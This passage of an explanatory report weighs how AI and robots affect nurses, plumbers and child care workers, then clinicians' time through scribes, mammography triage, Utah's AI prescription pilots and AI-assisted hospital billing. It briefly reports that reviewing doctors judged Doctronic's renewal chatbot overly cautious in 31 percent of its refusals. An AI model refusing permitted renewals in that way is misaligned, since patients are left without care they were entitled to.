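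The number of tasks is a poor guide to how people spend their time. The nurse's list also covers managers and researchers, so a nurse on a ward may not spend half of each shift on information work. The plumber's list also covers people who install pipes in new buildings. On that list, mending pipes and unblocking drains has an importance score of 66 out of 100, below reading blueprints at 76. That ranking hardly fits a plumber who answers household calls.

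Workers' descriptions of their conditions better show how physically difficult the work is. Among plumbers, 86 percent say they use their hands continually or almost continually, compared with 33 percent of nurses. Sixty-four percent of plumbers work in cramped spaces or awkward positions at least once a week, and 60 percent work in glaring or poor light that often. Nurses and child care workers more often work right next to other people, and about half of each group say they are close enough to almost touch them.

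### What exposure scores measure

Economists often summarise such task lists as a score for an occupation's exposure to AI. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had people and a language model judge whether access to such a model could at least halve the time a task takes without reducing quality. Felten, Raj and Seamans instead estimate how closely advances in AI, such as better image recognition, relate to each human ability, and then how much each occupation relies on that ability.

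A very simple score would count all information tasks, and no others, as exposed. On the counts in the table, nurses would score 52 percent, nursery workers 25 percent and plumbers 20 percent. But if the nurse's 14 information tasks took up only a quarter of working hours, AI that did all of them instantly would free a quarter of the nurse's time, not half. The score also doesn't show whether AI would replace or help the worker, whether an employer would find it worth buying, or whether the remaining tasks would act as weak links.

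Scores designed for language models also leave out what robots can do. The plumber's score would stay at 20 percent even if a robot could replace a tap.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) treat exposure scores as measures of technical potential and point out that few US firms were using AI in 2017. They also cite Nordström Skans and colleagues (2026), who studied Sweden's welfare sector (broadly, tax-funded services such as health care and schools). By their measure, AI had less potential to make these services efficient than other Swedish industries, but the gap shrank from 2013 to 2022. This is mildly encouraging for care, though greater potential does not mean that anyone is using AI. The comparison also ends in the year ChatGPT was released, so it misses most of the progress in generative AI.

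These services might become relatively more expensive even if machines took over an equal share of tasks in every industry. In the model that Bastani and colleagues use, automation raises wages, and public services employ more labour per unit of output than other industries, so their relative cost rises.

In the main scenario modeled by Bastani and colleagues, machines take over 2.5 percent of all tasks in public services and 5 percent elsewhere, and each of these tasks initially becomes 20 percent cheaper. Before wages change, this lowers costs by only about 0.6 percent in public services and 1.1 percent elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues assumed these task shares rather than deriving them from exposure scores, so the shares are not a forecast.

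### What robots can do in late 2026

Automating most of a plumber's work and much of a nurse's would require a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) describes most existing robots as pre-programmed or remotely operated machines for narrow, repetitive tasks. Parada works at Google DeepMind, which had developed AI models to control a wider range of movements. The table gives some of the company's results from humanoid robots, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

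| Task | Success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 46% |
| Tying a bin bag | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light bulb results matter for repair work because screwing in a bulb requires the robot to line up the thread, as a plumber must when fitting a new valve. A robot that could remove the old valve but not fit the new one would leave the household without water.

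On 10 November the company announced a better model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as its most capable yet for controlling robots. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates in the laboratory rose by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the type of task. The 200 or more tasks included tying a bow on a gift box and serving food with tongs. If the success rate for screwing in a light bulb rose by as much, it would be between 47 and 72 percent.

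Google DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. But 凤凰网科技 notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the robot was cheaper than a person.

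General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The test is less realistic than a factory trial, but it is closer to working in an unfamiliar place.

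The same model has also improved quickly with real robots. In a test by the robotics company XDOF, two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for an earlier OpenAI model two months before. The new model could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but it reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

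Playground calculates that if the recent pace of improvement continued for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each. This projects a year ahead from only three months of data. Even $12 would be expensive for many care tasks. The median pay of US child care workers is $16.82 an hour (O*NET OnLine), so five minutes of a worker's time costs about $1.40. At $12 a task, a robot would be more attractive for a repair that takes a plumber an hour than for wiping a table at a nursery.

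### A factory line and a stranger's kitchen

A robot on a production line handles the same few parts every day, and engineers can move the bins or change the lighting to suit it. A plumber who opens a kitchen cupboard may find pipes from several decades, a previous owner's repair and a stack of saucepans in the way. Google names unpredictable conditions and the need for large amounts of physical data as difficulties in robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A robot can get thousands of examples of the same movement in a factory but only a few in a single kitchen.

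Repairs also involve many steps that depend on one another. If a robot has a 96 percent chance of completing each step and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step job about 66 percent of the time and a twenty-step job about 44 percent of the time. Robots that notice an error and try again can do much better, but some errors cause damage before they can be corrected. A robot can pick up a bracket it has dropped, but if it cracks a pipe, water may flood the flat below before it can try again.

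A robot also has much less work to do in a home than in a factory. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years. A factory that uses it for 4,000 hours a year pays $5 an hour for it, while a household that needs it for 200 hours a year pays $100 an hour. A repair firm could share one robot among many customers, but it would have to pay for travel and perhaps for someone to carry the robot upstairs. Nursing homes and building sites fall in between, since they offer more regular work than one household but less predictable surroundings than a factory.

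The tests described so far took place in factories, laboratories or simulations. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in their training data. Tidying is a good test of whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar room, but it is much easier than repairing plumbing, and mistakes such as putting a plate in the wrong cupboard do little harm.

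### Why someone has to be there

Nurseries and hospital wards pay staff partly to be present in case something happens. Suppose a nursery worker looks after toddlers for eight hours and spends half an hour of that on records. If software writes the records, the children get more attention, but the nursery still has to pay for eight hours. It would save money only if the worker had been paid to stay late to do the records. Paid time would then fall from eight and a half hours to eight, or by about 6 percent.

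Cameras and sensors can do some of the monitoring, so one person can watch more patients. They may also detect a fall or a change in breathing sooner than a busy nurse would. But someone still has to respond. If each patient needs five minutes of hands-on help an hour, one nurse can't look after more than twelve, however good the sensors are. The practical limit is lower because two patients may need help at the same time.

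Care is hard to automate partly for a technical reason: machines can't yet safely lift a patient or separate two fighting children. Staffing rules add a legal obstacle. If a nursery must have one adult for every four toddlers, a robot that could do everything an adult does would not reduce the number of adults needed until the rule changed.

### Licences and responsibility for harm

In the O*NET OnLine survey, 57 percent of nurses say that a mistake in their job could have extremely serious consequences. Nurses also need a licence, which they can lose if they are careless. A machine has no licence, so a hospital that lets one give medicines must decide who is responsible for a wrong dose, and the hospital, the software company and the insurer would each prefer to avoid that responsibility.

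A common solution is to have AI do the work and a person approve it, which limits the time saved. If writing a care plan takes a nurse ten minutes and checking a draft properly takes four, the software saves six minutes. More reliable software might justify a quicker check, but if a rule requires a nurse's approval, a nurse must still spend some time on each plan.

Better AI can weaken legal obstacles indirectly, because regulators are more likely to relax a rule when they have good evidence that a machine is safe. They may still take years, and a profession that would lose work has a reason to oppose the change. Some rules also protect patients from risks that a trial would miss. Forecasts based only on what AI can do will therefore tend to place the automation of licensed work too early.

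### Whether people accept machines in care

Bastani and colleagues list a preference for human delivery as one reason automation may be slower in public services. Surveys suggest this preference is common. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, a Pew Research Center survey by Smith and Anderson (2017), 59 percent of US adults said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. The other 41 percent is a large share given that hardly anyone had used one, and opinions may have changed since 2017.

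An experiment gives better evidence because it involved a real choice. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would make the assessment, compared with a little over a quarter when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. The students may not have believed that description. Because the assessment was free either way, the experiment also doesn't show how many would have chosen the computer to save money.

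Whether better robots can overcome a preference for human care depends on the reason for it. Fear of being dropped should fade if robots become safer, but better lifting won't change the mind of someone who wants a nurse for the company. A lower price still could. Baumol's example of the wealthy giving up large household staffs suggests that people will accept less personal service when human labour becomes expensive enough.

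Preferences probably matter most in child care, because parents are partly paying for an adult to know and comfort their child. They matter least in plumbing, where most customers want only to have the leak fixed. Plumbing has the lowest exposure score of the three jobs in the simple count above, but the barriers to automating it are mostly technical. If robots become cheap and dexterous enough to work in unfamiliar kitchens, a plumber's work could change faster than a nursery worker's.

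## What AI has done for clinicians' time and patients' access

In medicine, AI has mostly taken over paperwork and, more recently, a few decisions that used to need a clinician. The time saved adds to patient care only if someone uses it to see another patient, spend longer with the same one or answer a request sooner.

| Step | What AI can do in 2026 | What a clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
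| Booking and first questions | Take a history and sort requests by urgency | Sees patients who need an appointment |
| Examination | Look up research for the clinician | Examines the patient |
| Clinical note | Draft it from a recording | Corrects and signs it |
| Scan | Score the image and mark suspicious areas | Reads the image |
| Prescription renewal | Check the request and recommend a decision | Reviews the decision, at least at first |

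Faster booking by itself does little to improve patients' access. If a clinic is full for six weeks, a patient who books in one minute instead of ten still waits six weeks. An AI assistant does add a visit when it fills a cancelled slot that would otherwise have gone unused. The best evidence on clinicians' time concerns writing visit notes.

### How much time ambient scribes save

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. In a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Over two months, the Nabla group's note-writing time fell by 9.5 percent relative to the group that carried on as usual, with a margin of error from about 2 to 17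 percent. The DAX group's time fell by 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. The two margins of error overlap a good deal, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is the better product.

Doctors used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits. If all the time Nabla saved came from those visits, and their notes normally took as long as any others, Nabla cut the time for each of those notes by about a third. Wider use might save more, though doctors probably chose the visits where a scribe helped most. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* describes a children's cancer clinic where few clinicians took up the software and repeat users saved time mainly in shorter visits.

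The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), is observational. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between 2023 and 2025. They compared changes in adopters' working time with changes among colleagues without a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, scribes cut note-writing by 16.0 minutes, or about 10 percent, and total time on the electronic record by 13.4 minutes, or 3 percent. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week, a gain of 1.7 percent.

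Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the comparison couldn't account for. But the saving in note-writing time is close to the better result in the randomised trial, so a figure of around 10 percent is fairly believable. Some earlier studies at single hospitals found savings of 16 to 20 percent per appointment.

The extra half a visit is relative to colleagues without scribes. In the unadjusted averages, adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, while their colleagues' fell from 26.3 to 24.5. Clinicians with scribes therefore had fewer visits than before, but more than they would have had without scribes.

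### Where the saved time went

If visits stayed the same length, 1.7 percent more of them would take up about 8 minutes of every eight scheduled hours, more than half of the 13.4 minutes saved on the record. The estimate is rough because the margin of error for extra visits runs from 0.17 to 0.81 a week, or 3 to 14 minutes. Another 2.6 minutes saved on writing notes seem to have gone into other work on the record. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure how clinicians used that time, but suggest they spent it checking notes, answering messages and dealing with test results.

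Little of the time saved went into shorter working days. Clinicians who adopted AI scribes had been spending about three and a half hours on health records outside scheduled time for every eight hours with patients. That fell by 3.1 minutes after they adopted the scribes, a change that could be due to chance.

The averages also hide a mismatch between the clinicians who saved time and those who saw more patients.

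| Clinicians with a scribe | Change in record time, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Change in visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.4 | +0.49 |
| Primary care | −25.0 | +0.18 (could be chance) |
| Medical specialties | −9.9 | +0.67 |
| Attending doctors and fellows | −8.2 | +0.24 (could be chance) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −39.3 | +1.94 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −21.3 | +1.02 |

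Primary care clinicians saved far more time than specialists, but their visits did not clearly increase. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients but are not doctors, saw about 6 percent more patients. So the effect of scribes on access may depend partly on how much these workers can legally do without a doctor.

Clinic timetables may be one reason for the small gain in visits. If a clinic has 16 half-hour slots in an eight-hour day, saving 16 minutes a day frees about one minute per visit, but fitting in a seventeenth patient would mean shortening every slot by almost two minutes. None of the five health systems required clinicians with scribes to book more patients. Requiring this might increase visits, but clinicians would lose the spare time that perhaps made them welcome the software.

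Clinicians seem to feel better with scribes. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors in both scribe groups reported less stress and a lighter workload, even though DAX had saved no detectable time. The doctors knew they had the new tool, so their survey answers are weaker evidence than the time logs. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-system study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to explain all of the fall in burnout that other researchers have found. Not having to type during a conversation may matter more. One doctor quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said the tool allowed conversations without looking away at a screen, while another found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

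Lower stress could improve access if it keeps clinicians in their jobs. If a group of 100 doctors loses 10 a year and each post stays empty for six months, preventing one departure adds half a doctor's working year, or 0.5 percent of capacity. Preventing three or four would add about as much as the extra visits. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure an effect on departures.

### What a scribe does to the cost of a visit

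The visit in the earlier example costs $200, including $30 for paperwork. If a clinic provides 1.7 percent more visits for the same total spending, the cost per visit falls to about $196.60. Cutting the paperwork cost by 10 percent would save nearly as much, $3. Given the margin of error on extra visits, the saving from them could be between about $1 and $6 per visit.

The clinic must also pay for the software. At an assumed $100 a month for each clinician, a scribe would cost about 80 cents a visit and leave a saving of roughly $2.60. Extra visits also use rooms and nurses' time, which would reduce the saving further. For clinicians who use a scribe in at least half of their visits, the saving before these costs is about $6.60, but only 32 percent of adopters used one that often. The saving may not reach patients and insurers, since scribes can also change what a clinic bills.

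If relative pay grows 2 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the increase would offset even a $3.40 saving in about a year.

### Reading scans with one radiologist instead of two

AI has saved a much larger share of clinicians' time in breast screening. The evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

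In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This triage gave more of the radiologists' time to the cases most likely to need it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

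Reading the AI group's mammograms took 44 percent less work, which implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. Radiologists using AI also detected 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

The final results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 cancers against 93 in two groups of about 53,000 women each, so the 12 percent reduction reported in many headlines could well be chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse,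 and it met that standard. That is enough for staffing purposes, because a hospital can save radiologists' time without putting patients at greater risk.

A 44 percent cut in screen reading reduces a hospital's need for radiologists by less than 44 percent, because they also do other work. If a department's 20 radiologists together spend a tenth of their time reading screening mammograms, the software frees the equivalent of about 0.9 of a post. Some of that time goes into investigating the additional cancers, and a department with vacancies would probably use the rest to read other scans instead of cutting jobs. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see AI as particularly useful where staff are short.

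The time saved also depends on how many radiologists read each mammogram before AI was introduced. Sweden used two, so AI could replace the second. A programme that uses only one has no second reading to remove. The software might still find more cancers there, but the radiologist would also have to check the areas it marked.

### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further and let AI take part in prescribing. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. The patient pays $4 and answers questions about their health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds a problem, it passes the patient to a doctor.

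AI could greatly improve access to care for some people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a new patient in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment, but only minutes for the chatbot. It cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

The time a renewal saves clinicians depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. If the patient would have needed a $200 visit, an automatic renewal saves the clinician the whole visit. But many clinics already put requests in a queue, where a doctor on duty approves them after a brief look, and automating that saves perhaps a minute or two. Some patients also already had a quick route without AI, because Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

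Early results suggest that the chatbot is cautious and that doctors usually agree with it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. When it declined to renew, doctors thought it overly cautious in 31 percent of cases. These doctors worked for Doctronic, which weakens the evidence, though the state has since begun an independent review.

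Use has been modest. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a doctor's blog post relaying figures from the radio station KUER. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns where both doctors disagreed with the AI. About three months into the pilot, the state wrote on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no reports of serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurement of benefits for later phases.

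Doctors object that a renewal is often a reason to see the patient. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. A patient who skips the visit frees an appointment for someone else, but may also miss a blood pressure check. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) makes the same point about preventive care.

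The state's memorandum defends the list of medicines by saying it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. The memorandum also proposes blood tests and doctors' visits for several medicines on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban. These checks would make renewal safer, but they would take up some of the clinician time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

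### When AI replaces an hour and when it adds a check

Scope-of-practice rules set out which tasks each kind of worker may legally do, and they can determine whether the same software makes or loses money on a $4 renewal. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spends two minutes reviewing each request, the review costs $5. If the doctor reviews only one request in ten, the average cost falls to 50 cents per renewal.

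In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the AI mostly adds a step. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample of renewals in the second phase. If the system keeps recommending renewal for 72 percent of requests, doctors would handle the other 28 percent and check a sample equal to about 7 percent of all requests, which would remove nearly two-thirds of the reviews.

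Getting there could take a long time. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the threshold used to be 250 renewals in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 before it can advance. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or under 67 a month. Ten groups of equal size would need 2,500 renewals, which would take more than three years at that pace. A Utah pilot can last at most three years, including both possible extensions. Common medicines would qualify sooner, and demand may grow.

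Utah has also allowed AI to write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health began a pilot for mild to moderate acne in September, with prices from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages: a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, and then reviews a weekly sample. The state's general guidance for such pilots is stricter at the start, asking for two doctors' approval. At that stage, an acne prescription could take more of doctors' attention than an ordinary appointment.

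Liability can keep a doctor involved even where no rule requires it. Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, and a doctor who may be held responsible for a mistake has good reason to keep checking. The company must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself, so even rare errors can be expensive. One $50,000 claim in every 10,000 renewals would cost $5 per renewal, more than the patient pays.

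A company could avoid that cost by shifting it to patients. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its current guidance bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that courts have yet to decide who is responsible when an AI renewal goes wrong (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

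Federal law adds another uncertainty. Utah can waive its own rules but not those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A later administration could reverse that position.

Medical organisations have pushed for more checks. Eleven members of Utah's licensing board called for a halt to the Doctronic pilot, saying they had learned of it from the news. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to preserve doctors' oversight. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but they can also examine patients, which the chatbot can't do.

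The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, reports that the doctors reviewing Doctronic's renewals agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, which is one argument for fewer checks. If that holds in the independent review, a doctor's approval may add little more than a second opinion would. But agreement is a limited test of safety, because a doctor who sees only the information the chatbot gathered will miss whatever it failed to ask. The presentation also raises the idea of licensing AI systems after a "digital residency" under state monitoring. Licensing would be the clearest way to let AI replace clinicians' time. About 40 more proposals for pilots were waiting for evaluation.

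### Shorter waits in a public system

Most patients of England's National Health Service pay nothing for a visit, so they can benefit from saved staff time only through shorter waits or better care.

Suppose a hospital clinic receives 1,000 referrals a month, sees 1,000 patients and has 4,000 people waiting, so a new patient waits about four months. If scribes raised the number of visits by 1.7 percent, as in the US study, the list would shrink by 17 people a month, and after a year the wait would be about 3.7 months. A 10 percent gain would cut it to about two and a half months. But if referrals rose by 2 percent while scribes added 1.7 percent more visits, the wait would hardly change. Patients would see no improvement, although AI would have kept the wait from growing.

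National figures had shown little gain by the time AI tools began to spread. In Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), the economist Andy Cates notes that UK health care productivity was still below its pre-pandemic level, despite bigger budgets. Cates argues that shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic equipment can outweigh the benefit of new technology. This is an example of the weak-link problem. If a patient waits six weeks for a scan and one week for a radiologist to read it, instant reading cuts the total wait from seven weeks to six.

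The Swedish trial has the same limit. AJMC, a US health care journal, quotes its lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that radiologists freed from screening could turn to other clinical tasks, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but the trial did not test that. Finding 29 percent more cancers also sends more women for biopsies and surgery, which could lengthen the queue at an already full surgical department, even though those women were diagnosed earlier.

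## Why savings in health care may not lower the bill

When AI saves a clinic money, patients pay less only if something forces the clinic to lower its price. In US health care, that pressure is often weak. Some software that lowers a provider's costs can also raise the amount the provider bills, and insurers and hospitals disagree about how much it has raised billing.

### Who keeps a saving

In an ordinary market, competition determines the pass-through. In a standard textbook model with n equal firms that all make the same saving, the price falls by n/(n+1) of that saving. Suppose AI removes the $30 paperwork cost from the $200 visit described earlier. The price falls by $15 if the town has one clinic and by $24 if it has four. If only one of the four clinics makes the saving, the price falls by $6.

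Insurance weakens this competition, because a patient who pays a flat $20 per visit has no reason to look for a cheaper clinic. Insurers bargain on patients' behalf instead. A simple model of the price they agree is

p = c + β(v − c)

where c is the provider's cost, v is the most the insurer would pay, and β is the provider's share of the gap between them. A $1 fall in cost then lowers the price by 1 − β. A hospital that no insurer can do without might have a β of 0.8, so a $30 saving would lower the price by $6, and only when the contract comes up for renewal.

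Medicare, the federal programme for older people, sets the fees it pays providers. When AI lowers a provider's costs, the provider keeps the whole saving until Medicare revises those fees.

The insurer or employer must then pass the lower price on to families. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so they receive the saving first. Other families depend on competition between insurers to bring premiums down. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, citing Reuters, reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026 and that the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million. How much of these savings will reach patients is unknown.

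### How one diagnosis raises a hospital bill

Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses and services that a provider records on a bill for the same care. It matters most in hospitals, because US insurers usually pay a fixed sum per admission, based on the main reason for the stay and whether the patient has a complication or another serious condition.

Suppose an insurer pays $15,000 for a caesarean birth without complications and $18,000 for one with a complication. A blood test shows that the mother is anaemic. She takes iron tablets and goes home on schedule. In the past, the hospital's coder might have overlooked the result and billed $15,000. Now software finds it and suggests a diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss, the doctor agrees, and the hospital bills $18,000.

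The treatment is the same in both cases. If the mother pays 20 percent of the bill, she owes $600 more, and the insurer will try to recover the other $2,400 through premiums. The software may also have saved $20 of the coder's time, but that is little compared with the extra $3,000.

Most diagnoses don't have this effect. About a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications, according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a critique by the coding specialist Cheryl Ericson. One complication is usually enough to reach a higher tier, so software can add the most at hospitals that used to record few of them.

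### Scribes and doctors' revenue

Doctors' bills can rise in a similar way, because insurers pay more for an office visit when the note describes a more complex case. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom adopted an ambient scribe. It measures billing in relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate to set the fee.

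Doctors with AI scribes billed 1.81 more units a week (5.8 percent) than their colleagues, according to UCSF. At Medicare rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. These doctors also had 0.80 more visits a week (2.8 percent).

If the extra visits were like the others, they explain slightly less than half of the extra units. The rest comes from a rise of about 3 percent in units per visit. Doctors who no longer had to type may have dealt with more problems in each visit, or they may have done the same work and billed it at a higher level because their notes were fuller. Billing data can't distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same codes. Insurers didn't reject a larger share of the claims, but that only suggests the notes met their standards. The adopters were also volunteers, like most of those in the five-system study.

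The extra revenue helps explain why hospitals buy scribes that save little time. It is about two and a half times the cost of a scribe, which the previous section assumed to be $1,200 a year. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, cites a health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month. That is about four times the UCSF figure, but it comes from a report that the scribe company Suki distributes.

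### What the Blue Cross insurers found

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans, has tried to estimate the cost nationally. In March 2026 it published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coding intensity rose fastest, the share of admissions with a recorded complication grew by 13 percentage points, from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with 4.2 points in the other hospitals.

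At the prices in the caesarean example, a 13-point rise would add about $390, or 2.4 percent, to the average bill. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that coding without a matching increase in care accounted for about a fifth of the increase.

One test of whether patients were really sicker used anaemia after childbirth. If more mothers were losing dangerous amounts of blood, hospitals should also have given more transfusions.

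| Share of childbirth admissions | Anaemia recorded, spring 2022 | Anaemia recorded, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia diagnoses grew fast | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, diagnoses rose by 8.3 points and transfusions by only 0.4. This is good evidence that severe blood loss did not triple. It doesn't show that the new diagnoses were false, because most mothers with recorded anaemia had no transfusion even in 2022. Part of the rise may have been catching up, since the fast-growing hospitals started well below the others. But catching up doesn't explain why they later recorded 50% more cases than the other hospitals.

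An audit of one hospital system gives stronger evidence of overcoding. The share of childbirth admissions with an anaemia diagnosis rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years, and an insurer's reviewers found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases they checked met clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the mothers had the condition. Because that limit is above 2.9 percent, some of the increase may be genuine cases that the hospitals used to miss. The system was an extreme case, and the insurer had an interest in the result.

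In September the association published a larger estimate of $942 million in extra inpatient spending in 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of it. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses rose too, again without more transfusions.

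The $942 million comes to less than $5 per person a year when spread over more than 100 million members. The estimate leaves out outpatient care, where the association's March analysis put most of the cost. Insurers also expect the effect to grow. AJMC (2026) reports that actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI-enabled billing as the top new pressure on costs for 2027, though Fortune (2026) notes that labour and supplies still account for more of the increase. Because insurers set premiums in advance, families could pay for this expectation even if it proves wrong.

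### How much of the increase AI caused

Insurance claims don't show whether a hospital used AI. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from timing, because coding intensity rose while surveys and press releases reported that hospitals were buying the tools. But in the fastest-growing hospitals, more than a third of the rise had happened by the third quarter of 2023, when few hospitals were using generative AI widely. Wennberg and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that coding intensity rose between 2012 and 2019.

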